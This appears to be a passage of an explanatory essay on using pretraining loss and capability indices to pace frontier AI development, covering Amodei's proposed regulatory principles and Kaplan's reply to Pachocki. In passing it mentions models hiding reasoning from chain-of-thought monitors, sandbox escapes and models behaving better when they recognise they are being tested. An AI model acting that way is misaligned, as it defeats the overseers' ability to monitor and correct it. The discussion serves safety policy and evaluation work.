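The proposed limit on how far AI may exceed human ability would apply even to perfectly aligned systems. Altman acknowledged that this was a high-level idea and that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Perplexity compares models with each other, so it is much less suited to setting such a limit. A company could ask programmers to guess its code token by token, but this would measure skill at guessing tokens rather than skill at programming.

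Amodei published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the same day. He set out five principles for laws that would apply only to frontier developers, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
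- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that had reached a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety standards.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei preferred capability thresholds to caps on computing power and wanted a qualified agency to set them. Like Pachocki, he proposed no threshold values.

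Amodei's principles require different kinds of measurement. To apply the waiting period, an official has to decide whether a new model is much more capable than the previous one, and a general scale could help with that. The mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, so they would need evidence from each domain. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of the waiting period that lasts only 14 days. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* argued that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and some lawmakers want to ban superintelligent systems.

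Thresholds based on training compute can miss capable models, which is a good reason to move away from them. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would have covered only large companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Even then, Anthropic wanted to switch eventually to capability thresholds. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, later disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far less. A 10²⁶ threshold would have missed most of them, including some that advanced the frontier.

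### Gains that pretraining loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first was that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

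Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The blogger thezvi noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are also close together on OpenAI's graph, although nearly three years separate them.

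Pachocki conceded in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without reducing perplexity. On his account, later training draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. Even if he is right, an attacker uses the finished model, not the base model, and GPT-4o's loss did not indicate that a model with the same loss would soon score 15 points higher. Loss therefore leaves out capability gains that matter a great deal when judging safeguards against misuse.

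It may matter less for monitoring, which was Pachocki's main concern. Much of o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from reasoning in words, which a monitor can read. Better pretraining also increases what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Pretraining loss might therefore be a useful warning that less of a model's reasoning will soon be visible to monitors. According to IT之家, Kaplan agreed that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without showing it in the chain of thought. He still thought developers could track specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as sandbox escapes, by strengthening independent monitors as models grow.

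### If loss became a target

Kaplan also warned that developers could game a limit on loss. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argued that they could change training to raise the loss without weakening the model, with almost no downside. For instance, a developer facing a limit based on code prediction might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it in a later stage.

A developer could also obey the limit on pretraining and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan thought this might increase the risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its automated tests also found less misalignment in larger pretrained models, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If size caused the improvement,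 limiting pretraining could make models less safe. But models have also become better at recognising evaluations, as Kaplan acknowledged, so the lower scores may partly reflect models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

These are good arguments against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would also keep loss and track three more things: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are close to the risks that worry both men, but measuring them again requires specific tests, which are difficult to build and interpret.

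### Comparing different developers' numbers

Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one model's tokens average four bytes and the other's average five. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.80 per token, the second's will be 1.00, because each of its tokens covers more text. Someone who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the second model was much weaker.

Developers can correct for this by reporting bits per byte:

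*bits per byte = L / (bytes per token × ln 2)*

Both models in the example come out at 0.29. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that the industry might need this unit. According to thezvi, he also reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Those two figures were directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test set.

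A shared unit doesn't remove the effect of different training data. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Kaplan observed that the two companies' curves can be compared by shape but not by height (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Comparisons between one company's models can also be misleading. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4. If the newer tokens are longer on average, the graph would make later models look worse than they are and understate the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small.

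Outsiders cannot settle the question because the test text is OpenAI's private code. If OpenAI published it, later models might train on it, and their scores would then mean little. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and test every developer's base models on it, perhaps through the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants. It would have to replace the texts periodically and check that the old and new sets gave consistent results, as exam boards do.

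Some outside researchers thought the measure was worth having even with these problems unsolved. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and create limits around. thezvi argued that how each developer's own models progress matters most at first, so the numbers need not be comparable between companies yet. Tracking each company separately would be enough to detect that its progress had sped up, but not to apply the same numerical limit to several companies.

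### Abilities that nobody predicted

Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted it. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

Log-perplexity can hide a large gain in a dangerous skill because it is an average over many tokens, and only a few of them may depend on that skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 in the test text depends on knowing how to exploit a software flaw. If a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 10% to 90%, its overall log-perplexity falls by ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002. Evaluators could not notice this beside a general improvement of 0.05, even though the model had gone from mostly failing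 at the skill to mostly succeeding.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth, so its log-perplexity is 0.79. The second gives the right answer 60% on seven questions and 40% on the other three, so its log-perplexity is 0.63. The second model has the lower log-perplexity but gets two fewer questions right. Such reversals are probably less common with large test sets and models trained in similar ways, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in perplexity.

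Pachocki sees the lack of foresight as a reason to have a limit. If developers cannot predict what will appear at 0.7, they should improve their monitoring before they get there. This is a reasonable case for caution, but the history is thin evidence for any particular limit because it covers only a few models from one company, and many other things improved along with perplexity. thezvi accepted Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but doubted that it showed the lower perplexity had caused them.

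### From a score to a safeguard

Kaplan's figures suggest that general scales could be useful even without exact thresholds. For example, a developer could review its safeguards whenever a model's loss was 0.02 lower, or its index score 5 points higher, than that of the last model it reviewed (both numbers are invented). After a review of GPT-4o, the index scores of o1 and o3 would have triggered new reviews, as would GPT-4.5's loss. Either measure alone would have missed at least one of these models. The triggers can be rough because an unnecessary review only means some extra testing.

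Loss has a practical advantage over hacking tests because the developer can measure it during pretraining, before training the model to act as an agent, and without running it on a simulated network. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's curve includes an unreleased model from November 2026, with a much lower loss than earlier models and a clear jump in capability over the company's best released model, Fable 5.2. Such a drop in loss would be a good reason to check the monitoring and containment before researchers start using the model, without waiting for a hacking test to confirm the danger.

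Anthropic could not judge from the score whether that monitoring and containment were good enough. Two models with the same overall score might differ greatly in biology and hacking and need different protections. Residual risk also depends on how often the safeguards fail, and AISI found only a weak relation between capability and resistance to attack. A developer could plot past models' hacking results against their general scores and extend the line to the next model. This only works once there are some results to plot, so at GPT-4's level nobody could have done it for the cyber abilities that appeared below 0.8.

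Officials would face the same gap if they had to justify blocking a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, shared by Anthropic with members of Congress, under which the US government could ask a court to halt a model only because of a foreseeable, near-term risk of very serious harm. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Officials might investigate a model because of a log-perplexity of 0.70, but to convince a judge they would need evidence about what the model could do in one of those areas and whether its safeguards would prevent the harm.
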